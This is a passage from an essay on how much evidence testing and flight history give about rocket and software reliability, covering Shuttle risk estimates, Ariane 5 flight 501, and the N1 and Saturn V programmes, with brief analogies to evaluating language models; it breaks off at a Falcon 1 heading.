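The real risk was far higher. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reassessed the programme's history with a modern PRA and 30 years of hindsight, and put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at one in 12. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody was dealing with the main dangers. (Hamlin's figure covers the whole mission, while Cross and Vesely count only failures during ascent, but that can't account for most of the difference.) At a risk of one in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row is about 12 per cent, so NASA had been lucky, but not incredibly so.

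Predictions made without hindsight varied widely. One early analysis put the Shuttle's risk between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, while another put it at one in 35, which was much closer. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried to estimate what a careful PRA would have found just before the Challenger launch. They removed from Hamlin's model what engineers learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and the resulting estimate was about five times too low. In both accidents, one part of the vehicle damaged another. Hot gas leaking from a booster reached Challenger's fuel tank, and foam falling from the tank broke Columbia's wing. NASA could not afford enough full-scale tests to find such rare interactions.

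Nuclear power has a similar record. Benjamin and colleagues note that a 1975 forecast put the rate of core meltdowns at one per 20,000 reactor-years, but three occurred in about 15,000, four times the predicted rate. They suggest adding a margin to the risk calculated in any PRA for a new system. The margin ranges from about the size of the calculated risk, for a cautious design with little time pressure, to nine times that risk, for a rushed project that takes a design well beyond what its makers understand.

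Hamlin's risk curve also moves in steps. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. The risk later rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, then fell by about 35 per cent after Columbia. They find that total risk took about 40 flights to halve across the Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz programmes, whereas Cross and Vesely's estimate nearly halves after one flight.

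Benjamin and colleagues measure how fast engineers made the rockets safer, while the beta formula gives the rate at which an observer should gain confidence in a rocket that keeps working. Both can be right for the average rocket. But a manager would be wrong to conclude from a falling risk estimate alone that the rocket is improving. The Shuttle's first 24 flights would have encouraged that mistake.

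*A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) allows for the rocket itself becoming more reliable over time. In its model, the chance of failure on flight number T is αT^(−β), where α is the chance of failure on the first flight and β determines how quickly that chance falls on later flights. Everett and Dezfuli treated every value of α as equally likely and centred their guess for β on 0.45, because the Shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV had values close to that. At the time, Falcon 9 had flown successfully 18 times and failed on its 19th flight, when a steel strut in an oxygen tank broke at about a fifth of its rated load.

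The model's estimate of the risk of Falcon 9's 20th flight was 6.2 per cent. Falcon 9's own flights suggested that it was getting slightly less reliable, and the model showed improvement only because it also used data from other rockets. The beta formula gives almost the same estimate, 5.7 per cent, for 18 successes and one failure. It would have given 0.8 per cent just before the failure, so a single failure, caused by a bad strut, raised the estimate about sevenfold.

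NASA wanted the risk to astronauts during ascent to be no more than one in 1,000. If the escape system worked 85 per cent of the time, the rocket could fail on at most about 0.7 per cent of its flights and still meet that limit. Everett and Dezfuli calculated that their estimate would not get that low until the 129th flight, even with no further failures. They add that NASA checks this requirement with a probabilistic risk assessment, the result of which they regard as "scant evidence" of the actual risk.

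### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

The Falcon rockets have launched 295 times without a failure since January 2025. That record alone is enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that their failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is as low as 0.7 per cent.

Any system that fails with probability p on each independent trial will pass n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no worse than p needs enough trials that a system with that failure rate would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time. This requires n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

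| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | For Cross and Vesely's average estimate to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 146 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | about 147,000 |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller, mainly because of the prior, which is what the analyst believes before the trials begin. The beta distribution puts a 36 per cent chance on a brand-new rocket having a failure rate below one in 1,000 flights, and a 13 per cent chance on a rate below one in a million. An analyst who doubts that any rocket is that reliable will need far more flights.

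No one will fly a rocket 2,995 times just to demonstrate its reliability. At the rate of 2025 and 2026, all the world's launch companies together would need more than nine years to make that many attempts. A computer can run millions of software trials cheaply, but the formula assumes that each trial is independent and resembles real use, and both assumptions can be badly wrong.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who suspects that test results tend to repeat. Their model has two unknowns, the overall chance of failure and the chance that one failure follows another. The assessor needs to specify only a few beliefs, such as 75 per cent confidence that the software fails less than once in 100,000 uses, rather than a complete prior. Salako and Zhao then find the most pessimistic conclusion that fits those beliefs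 and the test results.

If an assessor even slightly suspects that the tests are all effectively the same test, or that the checking system can't recognise a failure, a long enough run of passes starts to reduce confidence. Good software that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, but less than one chance in 20,000 of passing a million. If the tests are flawed in either way, even poor software may pass a million as easily as one. So after a million passes, the more likely explanation is that something is wrong with the tests. In some cases, a few scattered failures would leave the assessor more confident than none, because they would show that the tests can detect failures and don't all give the same result.

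The exception is software simple enough to have no faults, since it would pass every test. Confidence then keeps rising, but only up to a ceiling. If the assessor begins 70 per cent sure that the software is perfect and 10 per cent sure that failures cluster, the ceiling is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88 per cent, however many tests the software passes. Salako and Zhao do not think this exception helps with self-driving cars, which depend on imperfect machine learning. It's hard to see how it could help with a language model either. Three million prompts that a developer generates from a few hundred templates are far from equivalent to three million independent trials.

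Even when trials are independent, the number of passes needed depends heavily on prior beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, start with a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, 4,602 passes in a row justify 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 uses will also succeed. They then keep only the share of the prior's probability that falls in each of three ranges of failure rate, and assume the worst about how it is spread within each range. The same confidence then requires about 39,000 to 47,000 passes, depending on where they draw the boundaries between ranges.

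One failure worsens the result, and for some choices of range no number of later successes can make up for it. Salako and Muhammad also cite earlier work showing that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing than to restart the count at zero, as many testers would.

Testing alone therefore often cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate. Strong prior knowledge can supply the remaining evidence, but someone has to justify it. For rocket engineers, most of that knowledge comes from heritage, meaning designs and hardware that have already flown.

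### How far to trust heritage

Cross and Vesely leave the amount of credit to judgement. They suggest no credit for a company with an average development programme, so its first-flight risk stays at one in seven. A company that has found and corrected every hidden fault could claim credit for ten flights, which lowers the risk to one in 75. Companies would like to believe they are near the lower figure, but no one can know before launch that all the hidden faults are gone. Cross and Vesely want a company that claims credit to document the history of each part, its extra testing, and how the programme has dealt with known failures. They also warn that a new rocket may fail in ways that no earlier one has.

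In NASA's example, almost three quarters of the reduction in the rocket's estimated risk comes from the judgement to give credit to the upper-stage engine. Without that credit, the estimate would be 12.2 per cent instead of 9.0.

The RL10, a proven American upper-stage engine, has flown on a series of different rockets. Go's *A historical survey with success and maturity estimates of launch systems* examines 190 launches that used the engine between 1962 and 2005, most of them with Centaur upper stages. The upper stage failed 12 times, and only one of those failures came from a defective part. Go divided the launches into 19 combinations of rocket and stage, and found that upper-stage failures clustered in the first few flights after a change. The sample is small, since only 11 combinations flew at least seven times, but the pattern fits scepticism about heritage credit.

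The first Centaur to fly on a Titan rocket, for example, came after more than 30 launches of RL10 upper stages, but an installation fault kept its main engines from igniting. Much later, after nearly 80 launches with the engine, ground crews changed how they chilled it before flight. Air got in through a stuck valve, and the engine failed to start. Investigators found the true cause only after the same failure happened again the following year.

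Go separates failures caused by not understanding the conditions of flight from those caused by poor procedures, such as bad checks or faulty manufacturing. The first kind became rarer with experience, mostly within 10 to 20 flights. Procedural failures kept occurring at a fairly steady rate, and a new rocket brings new procedures. In *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*, Morse, Putney and Fragola similarly found that several of the Centaur's failures followed from changes engineers made to improve it or fit it to another rocket. They also found that its overall average understated the risk of the earliest launches almost tenfold and overstated that of the latest more than threefold. An analyst who uses a part's lifetime average for a new rocket may therefore be using a number that was wrong for both the part's earliest and latest flights.

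Heritage can still greatly reduce the risk of a first flight. The Thor rocket failed on 5 of its 10 launches in its first year. Delta's designers started from Thor and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues find that most of the unknown dangers had already been discovered by Delta's first flight. Mattenberger and colleagues also conclude that a part's heritage and maturity matter more to early flights than its calculated reliability.

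Delta's designers acted on a list of Thor's failures, which is different from assuming that a part will work because it has worked before. Williams and colleagues reviewed more than 50 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and deliberately left "legacy hardware" out of their list of root causes. The problems came from people testing old hardware too little, reusing its old requirements, or assuming that its unstated limits did not apply. Engineers also tend to modify old parts for a new rocket, which changes the parts' failure rates, according to *Data Applicability of Heritage and New Hardware for Launch Vehicle System Reliability*.

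Credit for past flights should therefore depend on how a part is used. If the upper-stage engine will burn for the same time as before, on a similar stage, with the same ground procedures, five flights of credit seems reasonable. If any of those has changed, it would be more honest to report the invented rocket's risk as between 9 and 12 per cent until new tests have covered the change. Ariane 5's engineers gave full credit to guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, and lost the new rocket on its first flight in 1996.

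## Ariane 5 flight 501: software proven on a weaker rocket

The guidance unit that failed on Ariane 5 had already flown on 57 successful launches of the less powerful Ariane 4, according to Furniss, who covered the accident for Flight International. On 4 June 1996, it stopped working about 37 seconds into flight 501, Ariane 5's first flight. The rocket swerved, broke up and exploded near its pad in French Guiana. Furniss reported later that year that the four science satellites on board were worth more than $500 million.

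The European Space Agency (ESA) and CNES, the French space agency, set up an independent inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Search teams recovered two guidance units from the swamp and savanna around the pad, and investigators read the error from their memories. Both units had been in good working order. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), published about six weeks after the launch, traced the loss to errors in the specification and design of the units' software.

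### The inertial reference system

An inertial reference system measures which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving, without any signal from outside. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, each with laser gyroscopes to sense rotation and accelerometers to sense changes in speed. Each unit's computer turned the readings into angles and velocities for the rocket's main computer, which steered by swivelling the nozzles of the main engine and the two solid boosters. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over at once.

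Before launch, a unit must establish its starting orientation. It finds the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. This process, called alignment, takes 45 minutes or more and works only while the rocket stands still, because the calculation treats the rocket's motion as sensor error.

On earlier Arianes, engineers left the alignment function running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control if controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds. Controllers could then restart the countdown without another 45-minute wait, which could have made them miss a short launch window. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and could not use it, but Lions says the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked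 well.

The requirement may have been obsolete even before Ariane 5. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005), drawing on a later paper by inquiry board member Colin O'Halloran, reports the board's best guess that the step that failed dated from an older unit with mechanical gyroscopes. When engineers replaced those with laser gyroscopes, they rewrote the program in a different language but kept the old requirement. Ladkin concludes that they reused a requirement, not software. That may be true of the change of gyroscopes, but Ariane 5's unit ran practically the same software as the one then flying on Ariane 4.

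### From an overflow to a break-up

The alignment function calculated a value called BH, for horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. The computer stored BH in a 64-bit format that can hold enormous numbers, then converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can only lie between −32,768 and 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and BH went over the limit.

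| Time after the main engine's ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 seconds | The units enter flight mode, with alignment still running |
| About 7 seconds | Lift-off |
| 36.7 seconds | BH overflows in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 seconds later | BH overflows in the active unit, which also shuts down |
| 39 seconds | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 seconds | Alignment would have switched itself off |

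The units shut down because their specification required a unit to report any software error, store the details in memory and stop its processor. A stopped unit could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation from scratch is too difficult. The main computer could not switch to the backup because it had stopped a moment earlier.

The active unit's final output was a diagnostic code, which the main computer misread as flight data indicating that the rocket had turned far off course. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct this nonexistent deviation, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Air pressure tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

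The overflow came about ten seconds before alignment was due to end. If Ariane 5 had gained horizontal velocity a little more slowly, it might have flown safely with the fault still in place, and that success would have looked like further proof that the software worked.

### The decisions behind the failure

Engineers had known that this kind of conversion could fail. Lions reports that an analysis of the code found seven variables that could cause the error, and the engineers protected four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because every check takes processing time and they aimed to use no more than 80 per cent of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that these three variables either were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

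For BH, that reasoning was correct for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables. Several partners in the project had agreed to the decision, but nobody had recorded the justification in the program itself. An outside reviewer would have struggled to find it among so many documents.

The same partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The board gives no reason. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, calls this a "very strange decision" because it made the fault harder to find in both reviews and tests. The supplier built and tested the unit to that specification, which did not include how quickly the rocket would accelerate sideways.

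Computer scientists have argued since about what kind of mistake this was. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, rejects the board's description of it as a software design error. He argues that the conversion did what its programmers intended, but the space reserved for the result was too small for the new rocket. Programmers cannot work out a rocket's velocity, so in his view someone responsible for the whole system should have given them the range. He adds that the flight would have failed in the same way if engineers had built the same 16-bit conversion into a chip.

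Le Lann is right about where the missing knowledge lay, but he disagrees with the board less than he suggests, since the board also wanted trajectory data in future specifications. Still, what the failure is called affects the remedy. More careful programmers could have added a check on BH, but only someone who knew the trajectory could have said the check was essential.

### Why 57 successful flights were no evidence

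If a unit works on 57 flights in a row, the formula for failure-free trials gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 5 per cent of flights. This holds only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and Ariane 5's flight differed from them early in the ascent, while the alignment function was still running.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that BH peaked between 9,000 and 11,000 on every Ariane 4 flight and rose in proportion to horizontal velocity. The conversion would work on all of those flights, but on Ariane 5 BH would peak at about 50,000 and the conversion would fail. Another thousand Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because none of them would have tested a value above 11,000.

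In this example, anyone who checked the size of BH on the old flights, rather than just whether the unit worked, would see a clear warning, because five times 10,000 is well over the limit. A record of successes doesn't show how close each flight came to failure, so measurements of the remaining margin are much more useful for predicting what a stronger system will do. The engineers knew that the new rocket would accelerate faster, but they also needed to connect that fact to a variable in a function that no longer had any purpose.

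Leveson's claim that safe use of software in one environment provides "no information" about its safety in another is a little too strong for flight 501. The gyroscopes, accelerometers and most of the software had the same job as before and did it properly. In *Ariane-5*, de Dalmau and Gigou review the flight data and report that flight control behaved normally until the inertial reference units stopped. Experience on Ariane 4 was good evidence about the parts of the job that had stayed the same, but it could not show which parts those were.

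For the same reason, the heritage credit that Cross and Vesely give to proven parts could not have made the forecast accurate. The unit seemed ideal for credit because it was almost unchanged, but the rocket around it was different. Ladkin's *The Ariane 5 Failure* connects the accident with the engineer Henry Petroski's studies of bridges. Petroski found that bridges often failed when designers extended a proven design, not when they first tried it. An upgraded Ariane 5 was also lost in December 2002 (Arianespace, *Inquiry board submits findings*, 2003).

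### Why the backup did not help

A backup protects well against random faults, since two units rarely break independently on the same flight. When a fault is random, it makes sense to shut down the broken unit, because the other one is almost certainly working.

Ariane 5's trajectory caused the overflow. Both units ran the same program on nearly the same measurements, so both were almost certain to fail, as were any additional identical units. According to Lions, the shutdown rule came from the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The rule switched off two units with working hardware because of an error in a calculation that the rocket did not need.

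Le Lann argues that engineers should use identical backups only if they can prove the design has no fault that would affect every copy. Otherwise, the backups should have different designs. That would probably have helped here, since a second team might have allowed more space for BH or switched off alignment at lift-off. But a second team given the same incomplete specification might have made the same mistake.

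Experiments give some reason to worry about that. Leveson cites work she did with John Knight showing that programs written by separate teams do not fail independently, because several of them tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. She also describes a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, not from the control software itself. An AI developer who uses a second copy of a model to check the first should expect both to fail on some of the same inputs, because they are likely to share many blind spots.

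A simpler protection, which the board pointed out, was for the units to keep sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation after the error. The guidance calculations were still sound at that point, so a unit that stopped the alignment and kept running would probably have saved the flight.

### The test that would have found the fault

Engineers could have found the fault before launch by testing the inertial unit on its own. They had rigorously tested it in environmental conditions harsher than they expected on Ariane 5, but they had never run it through the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. No test bench can reproduce a launcher's large accelerations, but testers could have fed the unit artificial accelerometer signals based on the predicted flight while a turntable rotated it. Lions states without qualification that this would have exposed the failure.

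The project had another good opportunity to find the overflow at the facility where engineers simulated complete flights. The engineers ran many closed-loop simulations, in which each steering command changed the rocket's simulated motion and therefore the next sensor readings. Some of these flights included abnormal weather and broken equipment. The simulations used much of the real electronics, but software models replaced the two inertial units. A model reproduces only the behaviour that its programmers know about, and they did not know about the overflow.

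The original plan had been to connect the real units and feed them simulated signals. In 1992 the project dropped that plan for four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified from their own tests.
- The electronics that produced the artificial signals were not precise enough to check the accuracy of the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate failures of the units only with a model.
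- The real units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would have complicated the connection and might have reduced precision further.

The board accepted all four as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. Engineers could have checked the guidance's precision by analysis and computer simulation, and a rougher test with the real units would still have shown whether the whole system worked together. The board found that including the units in the simulations "could" have revealed the fault, which is slightly more cautious than its finding about testing the unit alone.

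After the accident, engineers ran the units' software on a computer with the trajectory recorded on flight 501, and it failed in the same way. Before the launch they had only the planned trajectory, but a simulation based on it would almost certainly have overflowed too, because the planned flight was slightly faster than the real one. De Dalmau and Gigou report that after 30 seconds the rocket was 100 metres lower than planned and flying at Mach 0.53 instead of 0.56.

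After an accident, it is easy to name the right test, as Leveson warns, but much harder to show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. This warning applies less to flight 501 than to most failures, because the missing test was a rehearsal of the planned flight with the real equipment, and the project had once intended to run it. The manager of the satellite project told Furniss that management had refused to approve a system test when it chose the Ariane 4 equipment. "Somebody should have found the error," ESA's director-general, Jean-Marie Luton, said in Furniss's earlier report.

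Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, blame the accident on the reuse of a component without a precise statement of its limits. They do not consider it mainly a testing error, since, they argue, no one can test everything and the only fully realistic test is a launch. They propose writing a component's limits into the program as conditions that a computer can check. Anyone reusing the component would then have to confirm that the new system respects them.

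Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that this would have worked. The supplier did not have Ariane 5's trajectory, so its reviewers could have read a clear limit on BH without realising that the rocket would exceed it. The example check that Jézéquel and Meyer propose would also have missed the error, because it examines BH as a whole number, after the conversion that failed. Garlington thinks an integrated test would have caught the fault without any change to the program. His argument is stronger for flight 501, although a written limit would have given the people who did know the trajectory something to compare it with.

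A ground test could therefore have revealed the fault before the flight. The failure is evidence that a team can miss a fault for years even when it has the equipment and data to find it. The ground test was feasible because engineers could predict the new conditions accurately. Such a test is much harder to design when nobody can predict how a stronger system's conditions will differ.

### What ESA changed

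Several of the board's 14 recommendations, reprinted in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, concern testing. The board wanted a test facility that used as much real equipment as possible and realistic inputs, and it wanted a complete closed-loop simulation run before every mission. It asked for trajectory data in both specifications and test requirements, and for a review of existing test coverage. It also wanted engineers to identify every unstated assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and compare them with the limits of the equipment.

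The board also wanted the project to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off and to run no software in flight unless the rocket needed it. More broadly, it preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, and it rejected the view that software is correct until someone shows a fault.

ESA accepted all the recommendations. Its *Ariane 501* (1996) acknowledges that the tests had not represented real flight well enough, despite thousands of corrections during development. Each level of testing had covered only what the level below could not. This saves effort, but a gap at one level can go unnoticed at all the others if everyone assumes that somebody else has covered it. ESA now planned overlaps between tests of single units, stages and the whole system.

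The agency and its contractors turned the recommendations into more than 40 actions. De Dalmau and Gigou describe a new role, "Software Architect", which made one company responsible for understanding how all the software on the rocket worked together. Until then, the project had treated a unit and its software as a single piece of equipment and had not studied the software in the same detail.

The 40-second flight revealed some problems that earlier tests had not. Pressure fluctuations in the mechanism that steered the main engine probably came from air buffeting the rear of the rocket. Too much water in the trenches under the pad blew booster exhaust back towards the rocket, causing minor damage. A membrane near the equipment bay turned inside out when air escaped too quickly. None of these problems contributed to the explosion, and engineers found simple remedies for the water and the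 membrane. The upper stage never ignited, so engineers still had no evidence of how it would perform in flight.

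## Failures that appeared only in full flight: N1, Saturn V, Falcon 1 and Ariane 5 ECA

Engineers could have found the fault that destroyed flight 501 by testing a single guidance unit on a turntable. Other faults are much harder to find on the ground because they appear only when a whole rocket runs at full power, or only in the vacuum and under the heavy loads of ascent. The two Moon rockets of the 1960s, the Soviet N1 and the American Saturn V, had faults of both sorts, and their makers tested them in very different ways.

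### A first stage that never ran on the ground

The N1 stood 105 metres tall and weighed about 2,800 tonnes at liftoff, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The N1 Moon rocket*. It had 30 engines in its first stage, eight in its second and four in its third. Six of the first-stage engines were added late because the Moon mission needed more payload than the original design could lift. The extra thrust helped raise the payload from 75 to about 93 tonnes. Chertok (2011), in *Rockets and People*, describes the project, on which he was a deputy to the chief designer, Sergei Korolev.

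The N1's engines came in batches of six. An inspector chose two from each batch and fired them, and if both passed, the other four went into a rocket without having been fired. Each engine could be used only once, so the ones that flew could not be tested first. Every engine on a Saturn V, by contrast, had already been through three test firings.

If one engine in a batch has a defect that a test firing would expose, the inspector has a one-in-three chance of picking that engine. Otherwise it ends up in the rocket. Sampling is also poor protection against a weakness that all the engines share. Thirty flight engines come from seven or eight batches, which means about 15 test firings. If every engine had a 5 per cent chance of failing, there would be a 46 per cent chance that all 15 tests succeeded, but only a 21 per cent chance that all 30 engines worked in flight.

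By early 1969, engineers had fired a test version of the second stage once and a test version of the third stage three times. They never fired the first stage as a whole, because they had no stand for it. Leonid Voskresenskiy, another senior figure in the design bureau, had argued with Korolev that they should build one. Chertok admits that he and his colleagues sympathised with Voskresenskiy but did not dare to support him in public.

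The N1 had a monitoring system, KORD, to deal with engine failures in flight. It measured pressures, pump speed and temperature in each engine. If a reading went out of range, KORD shut down that engine and the one opposite to keep the thrust balanced. The N1 could lose two such pairs at liftoff and still complete its flight. But a pump explosion could destroy an engine in less than a hundredth of a second, too fast for KORD to help. Electrical noise from the rocket's generator could also register as a fault. Engineers measured up to 15 volts of this noise during ground tests and added capacitors that cut it to 1 volt.

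### The four launches of the N1

| Launch | Time until the engines stopped or the rocket was lost | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | 69 seconds | A fire led to false signals that shut down every engine |
| 3 July 1969 | 23 seconds | An engine exploded, and the rocket fell on its pad |
| 27 June 1971 | About 50 seconds | The rocket rolled out of control |
| 23 November 1972 | About 107 seconds | An oxygen pump exploded |

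On the first launch, small explosive charges opened the engines' propellant valves. The surge of current produced a signal like that of a runaway pump in engine 12, so KORD shut down that healthy engine and the one opposite it. The other 28 kept the rocket climbing. At 6 seconds, heavy vibration broke off a thin tube that led to a pressure sensor, and a second tube broke at 25 seconds. Hot gas from one mixed with kerosene from the other and caught fire. The flames burned through the cable insulation, 25 volts of generator noise got into the monitoring circuits, and all 28 engines stopped almost at once.

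The engineers had known about the noise, but they had designed the system's protection only for intact cables. Chertok thinks that firing the complete first stage, with its real cables and power supply, could have revealed much of what went wrong. That seems right, since the explosive charges and the vibration of 30 engines would both have been present on a test stand.

On the second N1, the oxygen pump of engine 8 exploded a quarter of a second before liftoff. The rocket still climbed about 200 metres, but all its engines except one shut down. The remaining engine tipped the rocket over, and it fell back on the pad with some 2,500 tonnes of propellant. The pad's designer estimated that rebuilding it would take at least a year.

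Engineers disagreed about why the pump had exploded. Nikolai Kuznetsov's bureau, which had designed the engines, blamed a loose object, perhaps a steel diaphragm from a sensor. An engine specialist named Raykov thought the pump's rotor had shifted slightly and scraped its housing, which is enough to start an explosion in pure oxygen. He had told Chertok two years earlier that testers once threw metal shavings and even nuts into a pump on purpose, and nothing happened. That counts against the loose-object explanation, though it doesn't prove the rotor was to blame. The disagreement mattered because if the pumps could explode without an outside cause, every engine was suspect and the flights would have had to stop.

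Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, criticised the approach in a letter to the responsible minister. Designers had carried over their habits from missile work, where they used up 20 to 60 vehicles in test flights while correcting faults. The Moon programme could not spare that many rockets. Krylov wanted engines that could run more than once, and stages that could fly after a ground firing without being taken apart first.

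On the N1's third launch, all 30 engines worked properly for the first time. Their exhaust jets merged into a single plume that twisted the rocket about its long axis with several times the force its controls could resist, and the rocket began to roll after 14 seconds. No calculation had predicted this. On the first flight, more than two years earlier, two engines had been off, and specialists concluded that this had kept the twisting force within the controls' limits.

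For the N1's fourth launch, engineers added four small engines to control roll, a fire-extinguishing system and new flight computers. Chertok and his colleagues realised they were practically testing a new rocket. Kuznetsov's bureau was already developing reusable engines, which engineers could test-fire before flight, but waiting for them would have taken at least a year and a half. The minister, Sergei Afanasyev, warned that one more failure might end the project. He and Chertok discussed postponing the launch, but neither expected the engine bureau to ask for a delay, and they went ahead.

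The fourth N1 flew smoothly for 106 seconds before an oxygen pump exploded, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Russian Mail-Order Ride*. The first stage was due to run for 112 seconds. The Soviet government cancelled the programme in May 1974, when a fifth N1, which would have been the first with the reusable engines, was almost finished.

### Saturn V's near-perfect first flight and troubled second

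NASA also flew all of the Saturn V's stages together from the first launch, a policy it called all-up testing. The slower alternative was to fly a working first stage with dummy stages on top, then add one live stage at a time. All-up testing takes fewer flights and shows early on how the stages affect one another, but a failure in the first stage leaves the others untested. The N1's designers made the same choice, so the two programmes differed mainly in their preparation before flight, when NASA fired its stages on the ground.

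The Saturn V first flew in November 1967, on the uncrewed Apollo 4 mission. *Selected Saturn V History* (Urquhart, 2010) calls that flight near-perfect. The second flight, Apollo 6, was also uncrewed. It launched in April 1968 and had a serious problem in each of the rocket's three stages.

The problem in the first stage was pogo, a lengthwise vibration in which a rocket stretches and shrinks like a pogo stick. George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, explained it to Congress in testimony reprinted in Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Fuel never burns quite evenly, so every engine's thrust fluctuates slightly. The fluctuation shakes the rocket's structure, the structure shakes the propellant in the feed pipes, and the uneven flow makes the thrust fluctuate again. If the structure and the propellant in the pipes naturally vibrate at nearly the same frequency, the vibration gets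 stronger with each cycle.

If each cycle returns half of the disturbance that started it, a steady flicker in the thrust builds up to twice its original size. At 90 per cent it builds up to ten times its original size, and above 100 per cent it keeps growing until something else limits it. Small changes to a rocket can therefore make a harmless vibration dangerous.

Apollo 4 had also vibrated, but only at 0.1 g (a tenth of the acceleration of gravity), well below the 0.25 g limit NASA had set for its earlier Gemini missions. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* attributes the difference mostly to the payload. Apollo 4 had carried a crude weight in place of the lunar lander, while Apollo 6 carried a test article with a real lander's shape and mass. Engineers had also accidentally tuned two of Apollo 6's engines to the same frequency. Urquhart gives another reason, that NASA had replaced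 flexible oxygen pipes with rigid ones because the flexible ones were hard to make. All of these changes may have contributed, and each meant that Apollo 4 had tested a slightly different rocket.

Pogo was also a known problem. It had affected repeated launches of the Titan II, the much smaller rocket that NASA used for Gemini, until engineers fitted devices to smooth the flow of propellant. But nobody expected a similar problem on the Saturn V, which used different propellants.

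In Apollo 6's second stage, a fuel line to one engine's igniter leaked, and that engine shut down. Someone had crossed the wiring of two oxygen valves, so a healthy engine stopped as well. The third stage's only engine had the same kind of igniter line. It ran once, but another leak kept it from restarting in orbit. Drew Ex Machina's *Apollo 6 the Saturn V that almost failed* (2018) explains that NASA had designed the guidance system to adapt to trouble during the ascent, and that the payload reached orbit. NASA reports that controllers then used the spacecraft's own engine to carry out part of the mission.

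The igniter lines had passed their ground tests partly because those tests took place in air. Frost protected the cold lines, and liquid air on the outside damped the vibration of a flexible section called a bellows. When engineers repeated the tests in a vacuum, the bellows shook violently and failed soon after the fuel flow reached its peak. The engineers then strengthened the lines and removed the bellows.

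### Astronauts on the third flight

The pogo vibration on Apollo 6 would have been severe for a crew. The automatic emergency detection system had registered one of the two signals needed to make an abort mandatory. The rocket's managers asked whether astronauts could fly on the next Saturn V even without a fix for the pogo. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, said they could not.

At one point, 1,000 engineers were working on the problem. They put a complete first stage on a test stand and tried injecting helium into the oxygen pipes. This made the oscillations worse in four of six engine tests at one site but removed them at another. The final repair trapped helium in valves just above the engines, where it acted as a shock absorber. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, the agency announced the solution on 18 July 1968, just over three months after the flight.

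NASA had planned three uncrewed Saturn V flights before the first one with astronauts. Its administrator, James Webb, agreed to skip the third, and in December 1968 Apollo 8 carried three people around the Moon. The pogo repair worked on that flight and on every later one.

No repaired Saturn V had flown before the astronauts boarded, so the decision to fly them depended on ground tests of the repairs. The tests were better evidence than usual because the engineers knew the causes and had reproduced the igniter fault. Even so, a different pogo vibration appeared on Apollo 8, in the second stage's centre engine. Engineers had seen no sign of it on the first two flights, which carried few instruments that could detect it.

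They judged the new vibration to be local and self-limiting, and several successful flights with it made it look safer than it was. On Apollo 13, the eighth Saturn V flight, it reached 24 g and made the centre engine shut down early, two days before an oxygen tank in the spacecraft exploded for unrelated reasons. The manufacturer had planned to fit a suppression device before that flight, but the work was late. The next rocket had the device, and the vibration stopped.

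Ground tests were only part of the reason for the Saturn V's better record. The N1 had six times as many first-stage engines, which worked at about twice the pressure and came from a bureau that normally built jet engines. But Urquhart reports that the Saturn V's first-stage engines performed satisfactorily on both early flights, and all of them had been run before. At least one of the N1's losses, and perhaps three, came from faults that similar testing could have exposed.

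### Falcon 1 and the thrust that air had hidden

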